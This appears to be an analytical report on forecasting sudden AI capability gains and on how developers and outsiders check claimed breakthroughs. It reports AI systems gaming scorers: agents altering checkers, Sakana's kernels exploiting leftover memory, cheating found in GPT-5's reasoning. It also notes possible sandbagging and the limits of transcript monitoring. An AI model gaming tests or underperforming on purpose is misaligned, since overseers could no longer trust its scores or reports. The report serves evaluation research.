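| 10,000 (fine-tuning) | 2.30 |
| 1,000 (fine-tuning) | 2.15 |
| 100 (fine-tuning) | 2.00 |
| 5 (ordinary prompt) | 1.80 (forecast) |

The model can't yet do the task from a prompt, but its fine-tuned versions can. The pattern in the first three rows suggests a loss of 1.80 for the last row.

Snell and colleagues tested the method on four skills that had already appeared in larger open models. They fitted the curve to checkpoints of a model with 3 billion parameters and checked the forecast against models with 7 and 13 billion. When they used all the checkpoints from the smaller model, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 of the true loss on every task. They then removed the later checkpoints to see how early the method would have worked.

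| Test | Computing power at which the skill appeared, relative to the largest model needed for the forecast |
|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging grammar) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.9 times |

If a developer quadruples the computing power of its largest run every year, these figures correspond to about six months to a year of warning.

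The success criterion was fairly loose. In a further experiment, Snell and colleagues predicted that Meta's LLaMA 2 models would begin to solve the difficult programming problems in APPS at a loss about 0.15 below that of the 70-billion-parameter version. They converted this loss to a model size of about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. By that conversion, an error of 0.1 in loss means misjudging the required size by a factor of two or three. Nobody can check the APPS forecast, because Meta did not train a larger model on the same text.

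The method also requires the forecaster to choose the task in advance and collect examples of it. Snell and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may help less with agents, which must combine many skills. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) instead uses records of successful work by fully trained coding agents to judge the potential of base models. Across ten pairs of models, its rankings closely matched the finished models' results on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software. Such rankings can help a developer decide which base model is worth the expense of further training, but they do not show when an ability will appear.

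### Separating easy and hard questions

An average can stay flat because some scores rise while others fall. Wu and Lo (2025) found this pattern in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, when they tested 56 models on MMLU and sorted its 14,042 questions by their difficulty for smaller models. As models grew, performance on the hardest questions got worse and then improved. Performance on the easiest questions improved, got worse and then improved again. The two trends roughly cancelled out until performance on the easiest questions began to improve again, and then the average rose quickly.

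In one hard question, the model must pick where heat does not flow from, according to the second law of thermodynamics. Small models tended to answer as if the word "not" were missing, giving an average probability of 18% to the correct option and 29% to the option that would have been right without the negation. A slightly better model may make this kind of mistake more often, because it has learned enough physics to identify where heat does flow from but still misses the negation.

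To make a forecast, Wu and Lo take only the models below the point where the climb begins and follow these steps:

1. They divide the questions into easy, medium and hard groups.
2. They fit one curve to the easy group and another to the hard group, using a continuous score.
3. They extend both curves to larger models and average them.
4. They convert the average into accuracy, using the relationship between the two scores in the smaller models.

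On MMLU, this method predicted the coming rise in accuracy, while an ordinary S-shaped curve fitted to overall accuracy did not. On a set of arithmetic problems, the S-shaped curve did reasonably well but did not predict that improvement would accelerate.

The researchers located the start of the climb from the complete results, including those for larger models, which a forecaster would not have. The fit also uses models right up to that point, so it gives little warning that a climb is about to start. For MMLU, the forecast extends to models with roughly 30 times as much computing power, but it relies on a flexible curve for the easy questions, and the researchers chose the curve's shape after seeing the pattern. Such curves can be badly wrong outside the range of the data. The method therefore plausibly explains some plateaus but is less convincing as a way to forecast when they will end.

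### Giving small models a hint

The longest-range forecasts of a skill that small models almost entirely lack come from van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*. They help a model by revealing part of a worked solution, and then measure how accuracy changes with both the amount of help and the model's size. Their formula is an S-shaped curve with adjustable upper and lower limits. Its central part is

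$$\sigma(\beta_1 C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)$$

where C is the logarithm of computing power and H is the amount of help. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the original test.

In the invented example below, a hint that reveals half the solution helps as much as a hundredfold increase in computing power.

| Computing power (operations) | No hint | Half the solution | Whole solution |
|---|---|---|---|
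| 10²⁰ | 0.03% | 2% | 50% |
| 10²¹ | 0.2% | 12% | 88% |
| 10²² | 2% | 50% | 98% |
| 10²³ | 12% | 88% | 99.8% |

Each of the two smallest models would usually score zero on a 100-question test without hints, so their results would be almost useless for predicting how larger models will score. When the two models are given hints, their scores are enough to estimate how much computing power and hints each improve performance. The 10²¹ model scores 12% when given half the solution, so a model with a hundred times the computing power should score 12% with no hint.

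Van Adrichem and colleagues tried this on Delphi, a series of open models trained with between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 10²³ operations. Using only models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations, they predicted the largest model's GSM8K score to within 3 points of the actual 25.9%. An ordinary curve fitted to the same models without hints gave a prediction 13 points too low. Including models trained with up to 10²² operations reduced that error only to 12 points, because nearly all of the models scored close to zero.

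The thousandfold forecast used a hint that combined, at each token, the small model's preferences with those of a stronger "teacher" model that could see the solution. H set the teacher's influence. The researchers also tested two simpler hints, which put the beginning of the solution in the prompt or hid some of its words. On Delphi, when computing power increased more than tenfold, the scores forecast with one of these simpler hints were much too high and those forecast with the other were much too low. Averaging the two forecasts worked well because their errors offset each other.

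Across Delphi and several families of finished models, hinting reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. The tests included AIME, a mathematics competition, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Part of the improvement in error comes from how badly the ordinary curve fails when it has almost no data. Given two small Qwen2.5 models, the curve predicted that a larger one would score nearly 100%, but the actual score was 12%. The average of the two simpler hints was only 3 points off.

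Chance differences between runs also affected forecast accuracy. For Delphi, the researchers trained extra models with different seeds and averaged their results. With only one seed for each size, the mean error of the teacher method rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points. A reliable forecast therefore requires repeated runs, although these take relatively little compute at small sizes.

This is the strongest evidence so far that forecasters can predict a jump during a plateau, but it leaves out an important test. In their main comparison, van Adrichem and colleagues excluded cases in which every model in a family scored zero. Including them would have shown how often the method predicts a jump that never comes. The method also needs correct worked solutions, which are hard to get for problems that no person or model has solved. Forecasts were poor when the teacher came from the same model family,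 so frontier developers may struggle to find a suitable teacher.

### Watching for precursors during a run

A developer may also want to use a series of measurements from inside the network to predict when a skill will appear in a run already under way. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested this with induction heads, the circuits that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. An induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer that attends to the previous token, so Howe used the formation of that head as an early warning of induction heads.

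Howe trained 30 small two-layer transformers on an artificial language, changing only the random seed. The copying skill appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Networks with earlier alarms tended to acquire the skill earlier (rank correlation 0.977). The alarm came a median of 975 steps before the skill, or about 15% of training.

A simple rule based on the training loss had the same rank correlation but gave a median warning of only 50 steps. It mostly detected the jump as it was happening. An alarm with a high correlation is therefore useful only if it also comes early.

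Howe then fixed the forecasting rule before testing it on new runs. For the first two tests, the rule was that the skill would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm.

| Change from the original runs | Skill appeared within the forecast interval |
|---|---|
| Wider network and less repetition in the text | 10 of 10 runs |
| New artificial language | 9 of 10 runs |
| New learning rate, with a revised rule | 5 of 5 runs |

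Howe had to revise the rule because the length of the warning depends on how fast the network learns. Halving the learning rate, which makes each update smaller, more than doubled the gap between the alarm and the skill. Across 80 runs, however, the alarm usually came about 84% of the way to the step where the skill appeared. The new rule multiplies the alarm's step by 1.11 and 1.36 to get the start and end of the forecast range. For an alarm at step 5,000, the forecast is between steps 5,550 and 6,800, most likely around 5,950. If the same fraction held in a large run where a skill appeared on day 60, the developer would get about nine days' notice.

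To test for false alarms, Howe set up runs in which the skill could not develop, for example by removing all repetition from the text or using only one layer. The simple alarm did not go off in these runs with the original language, where attending to the previous token helped only with copying. Howe then designed a language in which attending to the previous token also helped with other predictions, and the alarm went off in all ten runs in which the skill could not develop.

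These false alarms disappeared when the alarm required both the internal signal and an early sign of copying in the model's behaviour. In ten successful runs, the combined alarm predicted the order of arrival perfectly and gave a median warning of 1,900 steps. It gave no false alarms in ten runs, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 26% (at 95% confidence), so it needs a larger test.

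Howe's experiments use an unusually careful definition of a forecast, but they cover only one skill in small networks. The method works only if researchers already know which circuit comes before the skill, and they don't know this for most of the worrying abilities. In public checkpoints from the Pythia and OLMo language models, the earlier head also formed first, but the timing could not be tested across seeds. Frontier model developers usually have only one full-size run and no blocked copies to compare it with.

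In one set of grokking runs, no method Howe tried gave a useful warning while keeping false alarms at or below 5%. Some networks that never generalised showed stronger signs of progress than successful networks did before their jump, so a precursor may be necessary for a skill without being enough to produce it.

### Human forecasts

People can combine evidence that no single curve includes, such as investment plans, new training methods and private conversations. But Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that most people had expected too little.

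| Group | Error |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions | Among the largest underestimates |
| General public | Among the largest underestimates |
| AI experts | Smaller underestimates |
| AI company leaders | Slight overestimates |

Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Company leaders, by contrast, expected progress too soon. Todd suggests that someone who read their six-month predictions as six to 18 months would have done well.

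Todd was more optimistic than most, but he also underestimated progress. In March 2025, he predicted a best score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. Models reached 94% by September 2026. Scores can rise quickly in the middle of a test's range, so the error in time is more informative than the 62-point error in score. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the best score was already 40.7% at the end of 2025, so Todd's forecast was at least a year too slow.

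Shorter-term forecasts were more accurate. In the survey that Epoch AI reviewed, the median prediction for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, which was almost exactly right. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the median prediction was 60% and the actual result was 72.6%. The largest miss was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where forecasters expected 62% and models reached 82%.

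The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports that the same survey underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. The review also grades the project's own forecasts from the scenario *AI 2027*, and it shows how much the details of a model can matter. METR's 80% time horizon for coding grew at 1.04 times the pace of one central forecast from April 2025, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown in the project's original graph, which contained an error.

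Even forecasts for a few months ahead can quickly become outdated. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that its author's mid-January forecast for time horizons that year already looked clearly too low by early March. Its author had also predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. That prediction seemed to have failed too after AI systems proved dozens of theorems, but on closer examination the failure was less clear. Forecasts about real achievements need precise terms, or people may disagree about whether they came true.

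These scorecards are good evidence that forecasters underestimated recent progress, but weaker evidence about which forecasters to trust next. The questions all cover the same short period, so one general speed-up could have made most of the forecasts wrong in the same direction. Someone who always predicts rapid progress will look skilful during a fast period. Company leaders have an advantage because they know about unreleased models, but they also have a commercial reason to sound optimistic.

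### From loss to particular abilities

Even a developer that could predict its next model's loss perfectly would not know which new abilities the model would have. When OpenAI published its loss record in November 2026, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss (quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase).

Yudkowsky's claim is hard to prove, since someone may have made such a prediction privately. OpenAI's forecast for HumanEval shows that developers can sometimes predict how well a model will do at a chosen skill, but that forecast started from problems that smaller models could already solve. Yudkowsky is describing the harder task of listing in advance what a model at a new level of loss will be able to do for the first time.

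Loss gives little help in forecasting a jump because a rare skill hardly changes the average. Better prediction of common phrases may also lower the loss a lot without adding any skill that anyone cares about. In an extreme example from Ivanov, a model that never outputs the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, because it gives zero probability to text that contains one, but it could still be extremely capable.

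The relationship between loss and capability also changes over time. In the data on open-weight models described earlier, capability rose even at a fixed loss, 52% as fast as it did at the frontier of those models (95% interval 35% to 75%).

This drift can make a forecast wrong even if the loss prediction is correct. At Ivanov's rate of 6.9 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a forecaster using an 18-month-old relationship between loss and capability would predict a score about 10 points too low. That is about nine months of progress at the open-weight frontier's pace of 13.3 points a year. Re-estimating the relationship with each new model would reduce the error, but a new reinforcement learning method could change the relationship again before the next release.

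Ivanov draws a similar conclusion about proposals to slow AI development by limiting loss. If the open-weight result held for the leading closed models, a limit would slow progress by about half at most, because other improvements would continue. He is unsure that it would hold, especially because developers who could no longer reduce loss would have a strong reason to put more effort into those other improvements.

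## How developers test whether a sudden gain is real

Forecasters rarely specify which ability will appear next, so developers often learn of a jump from a surprising test score. The model may have improved, but luck, leaked questions, better tools or a loophole in the scoring can produce the same score. Developers can distinguish between these explanations by changing one test condition at a time.

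In a hypothetical case, a developer tests a model every evening on 200 programming tasks. Each task has ten parts, and a solution counts only if all ten work. Monday's checkpoint solves 20% of the tasks and Friday's solves 60%.

### Luck and all-or-nothing scoring

The cheapest check is to run the test again. Language models choose tokens partly at random, so one checkpoint can get different scores on two runs. If two checkpoints score p₁ and p₂ on n independent tasks, the standard error of the difference is

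$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

Suppose a model's score rises from 20% to 60% between two tests. With 200 tasks in each test, the standard error of the 40-point gain is 4.5 points, so the true gain probably lies between 31 and 49 points. With only 20 tasks, it could be anywhere from 12 to 68. If the developer repeats both tests ten times and the scores average 22% and 58%, the gain is 36 points, and luck accounted for the other 4.

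METR runs an agent six times on each task, but repeated runs cannot correct for an odd selection of tasks, so its time horizons still depend on which tasks are in the set. The essay *How to game the METR plot* gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes even though it succeeded on almost 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours. It had failed every task lasting two to four hours, which pulled the fitted curve down.

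Skills can appear at different times in training runs with different random seeds, so a sudden gain may be partly due to chance. To check, the developer can return to a checkpoint saved before the gain and repeat the training with the examples in a different order. If the gain reappears, it did not depend on the original order.

The next check is to rescore the answers from every evening with partial credit.

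| Checkpoint | Parts that work | Whole tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 86.0% | 22% |
| Tuesday | 87.0% | 25% |
| Wednesday | 88.0% | 28% |
| Thursday | 89.0% | 31% |
| Friday | 94.7% | 58% |

The share of broken parts halves between Thursday and Friday, so the developer should look for something that changed on Friday. If the middle column had risen evenly all week, all-or-nothing scoring would have been the likely cause of the jump.

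### Questions the model has already seen

Contamination means that test questions or answers were in the training data. It can produce a jump if the leaked material enters training between two checkpoints. To detect it, the developer commissions 200 tasks written after the training data was collected. The new tasks must be about as hard as the old ones, which the developer can check by testing an older model that has seen neither set. Monday's checkpoint solves 20% of the new tasks and Friday's solves 48%. That gap is 28 points, compared with 36 on the old tasks, so contamination explains about 8 points of the original gain.

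In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test caused the remaining failures. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites flawed tests and contamination as reasons.

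Engineers examined 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and found serious flaws in about 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, and others checked for features it left out. If no one could pass those 82 problems honestly, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, barely above the best models.

A model that remembers the original fix can pass such a test anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a new parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the parameter and the approximate software version that introduced it. The 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the field's total gain over the previous six months. OpenAI did not show that contamination explained all 31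 solutions.

OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave the fix with the correct line numbers from only a problem's identification code. This is conclusive evidence that the models had seen some of the answers, but it does not measure how many points they gained, because a model may remember a fix that it could have worked out anyway. OpenAI switched to SWE-bench Pro, where the same procedure found fewer and milder cases.

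### The same tools for the old model

On Friday, our developer had also introduced a new harness with a debugger and twice the token budget. Monday's checkpoint had been tested without either. With both, it solves 32% of the new tasks instead of 20%, and the gap falls to 16 points.

A fair comparison may need different prompts for different models, since each responds best to its own. But a developer who adjusts prompts while watching the test scores will fit them to the test. METR therefore uses a small set of practice tasks to choose the harness and fix avoidable failures, then measures the model on a separate, larger set. It also checks whether the model had enough tokens to finish the tasks.

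Published scores for old models can be a poor baseline. In January 2026, METR re-tested several models after enlarging its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and changing the software that runs them. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while one GPT-4 version's fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. The ratio between the two horizons rose from 16 to 59, although neither model had changed.

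METR attributes most of these shifts to the new tasks and chance. The new software made a smaller difference. On the original tasks, o3's horizon was 94 minutes with the old software and 78 with the new, but on the enlarged set the results differed by only three minutes.

### Gaming the scorer

Scorer gaming, or reward hacking, means earning credit without doing the task as intended. For example, an agent might change the program that checks its work or find a stored copy of the answer. This can raise a score substantially. An agent that really solves 30% of tasks and games the scorer on a fifth of the others would appear to solve 44%.

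Gaming can also produce a sudden jump. Reinforcement learning rewards a successful trick just as it rewards a correct solution, so a trick that works on many tasks can spread quickly once the model has found it. The resulting score curve has the same plateau and steep rise as one produced by a real skill.

Developers can check whether a gain is real by reading transcripts of the runs, especially the successful ones. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs. Several people then review each flagged run before METR settles its score. In the January update, METR also changed or removed tasks that were easy to game, had confusing instructions or were scored incorrectly.

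METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an AI review of GPT-5's written reasoning that found many cases of cheating. The review also helped METR judge that the model was probably not hiding abilities by underperforming on purpose. Such reviews can miss cheating that the model never mentions in its reasoning, so the true number of cases may be higher.

In our example, the transcripts show that Friday's checkpoint earned 5 of its 48 percentage points by gaming the test, and Monday's earned 1 of its 32 that way. The corrected scores are 43% and 31%.

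### Finding the cause of what remains

Twelve of the original 40 points remain. During the week, the developer had added new programming exercises to the training data and cut the learning rate. To find out which change mattered, the developer goes back to Monday's checkpoint and repeats the week's training with one or both changes left out, a method called ablation.

| Training from Monday to Friday | Score on Friday |
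|---|---|
| Both changes | 43% |
| Without the new exercises | 36% |
| Without the cut in learning rate | 39% |
| Without either | 33% |

Ordinary training would have raised the score from 31% to 33%. Beyond that, the exercises alone add 6 points and cutting the learning rate alone adds 3, but the two together add 10. Because each change adds one point more when combined with the other, there is no single correct way to divide the 10 points between them.

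The full account of the jump is now as follows.

| Source | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Luck in the first measurement | 4 |
| Contamination | 8 |
| Better tools and a larger token budget | 12 |
| Scorer gaming | 4 |
| Training | 12 |
| **Total** | **40** |

The 12 points from better tools are useful to customers, but the developer could have had them on Monday.

Ablating part of the training process is expensive because each ablation needs another training run. Developers can save money by using smaller models, but they may then dismiss a method that helps only at scale. Some causes can't practically be ablated. For example, nobody can repeat a year of a company's research with AI assistance removed, so METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had to rely on evidence with several plausible interpretations.

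The last check is whether the gain extends beyond programming. The developer should choose the other fields before seeing any results. If 20 fields have not changed but each has a 5% chance of appearing to improve, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. If the developer had picked contract review and chemistry, which the week's training did not target, and both scores moved by less than a point, the gain would be real but narrow. The speed-up that Epoch AI found in programming and mathematics needs the same check, because developers had deliberately worked on both.

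### When the test runs out of hard tasks

A test can also hide a real jump. A reliable time horizon requires plenty of tasks that the model fails. In METR's January set, only 31 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and used estimates for the rest.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimated horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, the model could have been four months behind that estimate or almost nine months ahead of it. With this much uncertainty, a jump worth half a year of progress could easily go undetected.

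METR's November 2026 update added much longer tasks, which produced the horizons of up to 27 hours mentioned earlier. But longer tasks are expensive to test on people, since two attempts at each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours would take 3,200 hours of expert work. Kinniment and colleagues also found that models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks, so human results no longer help much in distinguishing strong models.

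METR therefore included more open-ended tasks, where scoring depends on human judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two. Models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Models have plenty of room to improve on such tasks, but a sudden gain would be harder to confirm because the judges may disagree or change their standards.

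The choice of method also adds uncertainty. METR (2026) estimates that task selection can often shift a horizon by a factor of two in either direction. For recent models, fitting other reasonable curves lowers the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raises the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although a systematic error in the completion times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3. If the error multiplies every model's horizon by the same amount, it cancels out when a developer compares two models. It would not cancel if, for instance, METR had hired more skilled people for the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler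 could not check whether this happened.

Equal proportional increases in an AI system's time horizon may not mean equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 26 AI systems to estimate how much harder tasks become for AI as they take people longer. Difficulty hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. A tenfold increase in horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

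A large gain on clean, self-contained tasks may also shrink in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index with data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is weak evidence against METR's direct measurements because it relies on extrapolations, but it is better evidence that a developer should test a new model on its own everyday work before announcing a breakthrough.

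### When developers run the tests

Thorough testing is too slow to run nightly. METR's time-horizon evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, mostly because software breaks, tasks need repair and people have to review suspicious runs. Developers can run quick automated tests much more often and save the full set for certain points in development.

The companies' safety frameworks, their published rules for handling dangerous abilities, have set these points differently. Several rules use effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computation. The table compares Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The companies revise their frameworks often, so each rule applies to the version from the year shown.

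| Framework | Early rule for repeating tests | Later rule |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: every fourfold increase in effective computing power, and every three months | 2024: a fourfold increase, or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation |
| OpenAI | 2023: every twofold increase | 2025: no fixed multiple |
| Google DeepMind | 2024: aim for every sixfold increase, and every three months of fine-tuning progress | 2025: no fixed multiple |
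| EU code | 2025: lighter tests at points the developer sets, for example by time, computing power or stage of development | |

Fixed multiples sound frequent but leave long gaps within a single run. If a developer tests at the end of a run and the previous test came when the run had used 1/k of that computing power, the share of the run between the tests is

$$1 - \frac{1}{k}$$

If a developer tests a model each time its training compute grows by a set multiple, and the last test falls at the end of the run, the gap before that test covers 50% of the run's compute for a twofold interval, 75% for a fourfold interval and 83% for a sixfold interval. In a 100-day run at constant speed, a developer with a fourfold rule might test on day 25 and day 100. If a dangerous skill rises from 5% to 80% between days 40 and 42, the developer finds it 58 days late and cannot tell from the two results whether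 the skill jumped in two days or climbed steadily over 75. Induction heads formed within 1 to 2% of a large model's run, so a jump this narrow is plausible for at least some skills.

Developers can test saved checkpoints afterwards to find out when the skill appeared. This helps explain the jump, but if staff were already using the model, it comes too late to prevent any harm from that earlier use. Frequent automatic tests shorten the delay if someone has written a test for the skill.

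### Safety margins

Even a well-timed test may miss a step change. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) raises this doubt about Anthropic's biology tests of Claude Mythos 5.2. In one exercise, teams of experts wrote research reports with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

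Mowshowitz agreed that this modest improvement did not put the model over Anthropic's next threshold, but wanted to know what result would have. He expects that someone will eventually find a way around the models' current weaknesses, and wrote, "I am not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance". The worry is reasonable because better elicitation can make an existing model much more capable, and tests during training, however frequent, cannot catch gains from a method found after release.

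Developers' frameworks can include a safety margin, so that the developer acts before the model reaches the dangerous level. Anthropic's 2023 policy set a margin of a sixfold increase in effective computing power, wider than the fourfold gap between tests, which left some room for error and for better elicitation. But a margin measured in computing power protects against a jump only if ability grows fairly smoothly with computing power. Suppose a skill becomes dangerous when the model scores 60%, and the developer sets the alarm at 30%. The alarm comes in time if the score rises by less than 30 points between tests, but if it rises from 5% to 80%, the model is already past the dangerous level when the alarm goes off.

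A developer can also apply stronger safeguards than the test results require. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic judged with some uncertainty that the model was below the higher biological threshold, and kept the safeguards it had used for Fable 5. For cybersecurity, where the model's abilities had grown, the company chose a wider safety margin and accepted that its filters would block some harmless requests. These precautions can work even if the tests have underestimated the model. They limit what outside users can do with the abilities the filters cover, but offer little protection against unexpected abilities or those that appear while the model is still in training.

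## How outsiders judge a claimed breakthrough

A developer can rerun a test or go back to an old checkpoint, but outsiders usually have only what the company chooses to publish and must decide how much of it to take on trust. The table lists five kinds of evidence, starting with the kind that requires the least trust.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| An output anyone can check | The answer is correct | How often the system fails, what each success costs, what else it can do |
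| A released model | Success and failure rates on tests that outsiders choose | Why the model improved, and how good the unreleased models are |
| Access for an independent evaluator | Whether internal records support the company's account | Whatever the evaluator may not publish |
| A developer's own chart | The trend according to the company | Which tests and models the company left out |
| A rumour | A subject worth asking about | Almost everything else |

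The evidence is ordered by reliability rather than breadth. A correct proof is certain but covers only one problem, while a chart may cover three years of progress but be misleading.

### Two claims that failed

In February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes kernels, the small programs that do the heavy calculation on Nvidia's chips. Sakana reported that its kernels could run 10 to 100 times faster than ordinary versions. It published the code, and other programmers soon ran it. Lucas Beyer, then a researcher at OpenAI, reported that one kernel advertised as 150 times faster than the original was three times slower.

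The test was faulty. It compared each new kernel's output with the ordinary version's, but some kernels received a piece of memory that still held the correct answer, so they passed without doing all the work. Sakana acknowledged that its system had found a way to cheat, and revised its results. The company had missed this scorer gaming, but outsiders caught it quickly because they had the code.

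Simple arithmetic can raise suspicion before anyone runs such a program. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices the ordinary way takes about 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations. On a chip that performs at most 10¹⁴ operations a second, that takes at least 1.4 milliseconds. If the existing program takes 2.5 milliseconds, a new one that does the same operations can be at most 1.8 times as fast. A reported 150-fold speedup would mean that the new program avoids most of the work, either because it uses a much better method or because a fault in the test lets it.

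The other failed claim concerned problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In October 2025, OpenAI vice-president Kevin Weil wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, objected that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems, and Weil deleted the post.

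The solutions were correct, but they had already been published. Finding forgotten papers is useful, though it is a much more ordinary ability than solving problems that mathematicians could not. Verifying a claim of discovery therefore requires searching the literature as well as checking the answer.

### Two claims that held

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved another of Erdős's conjectures, about how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give n − 1 such pairs, and a suitable grid does somewhat better. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that the number can grow only barely faster than n:

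$$u(n) \le n^{1+o(1)}$$

Here u(n) is the largest possible number of pairs, and o(1) is a term that shrinks to zero as n grows. A disproof must show that, for some fixed ε > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with more than n^(1+ε) pairs.

Nobody can check the claim by drawing points and counting pairs. If ε were, hypothetically, 0.01, the number of pairs per point would reach ten only at around 10¹⁰⁰ points. Checking the claim therefore requires following the proof, which nine outside mathematicians verified, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026).

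The Jacobian conjecture is much easier to test. It concerns maps that take a list of numbers to another list by means of polynomials. One example is

$$F(x,y) = (x + y^2,\; y)$$

The Jacobian determinant, which measures how much a map stretches space near each point, equals 1 everywhere for this map. The map also has a polynomial inverse, which subtracts y². The conjecture was that every polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant has a polynomial inverse.

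The Jacobian conjecture says that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse if its Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant. By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that this is false in three or more dimensions. Readers can verify the counterexample without trusting Anthropic, by computing the determinant and confirming that the map sends two different points to the same place, which rules out an inverse. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that it is extremely quick to verify and that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.

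### What a correct answer leaves open

Solving a problem that experts had worked on for decades is strong evidence of the best a system can do. It is weak evidence of how the system usually performs, because companies rarely publish their failures. If the attempts are independent, a model that solves 1% of open problems has a 95% chance of solving at least one of 300. The announcement would look the same if the model had tried two problems and solved both. The success rate also affects the cost of a solution. If each attempt costs $1,000, a solution costs $100,000 on average at a 1% success rate and $2,000 at 50%.

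Outsiders need the full list of problems the company tried, preferably drawn up before the attempts, to work out the success rate. They also need to know how much people helped, for instance by choosing promising problems or discarding bad drafts. They need separate tests to judge how broad the model's abilities are, since mathematics has unusually clear right answers and a model that proves theorems may still be poor at contract law.

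Outsiders can test a released model themselves by writing fresh questions, counting the failures and measuring the cost of each attempt. They still don't see the training, so they can establish that the model improved but can seldom explain why.

Releases also lag behind progress inside the company, so a better date for measuring a trend is the day most employees could start using a model, which Anthropic disclosed to METR. Users may also not see everything a model can do. Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, guesses that AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users do. o3 scored higher on ARC-AGI when it was given many more attempts, which shows that the amount of computing power matters.

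### Access for an independent evaluator

Evaluators with access can examine unreleased models and internal records, but the terms of access vary widely. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. Anthropic could edit the published summary, and METR signed off on the final text.

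Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had less material for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They saw only the company's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto their review, although it removed nothing.

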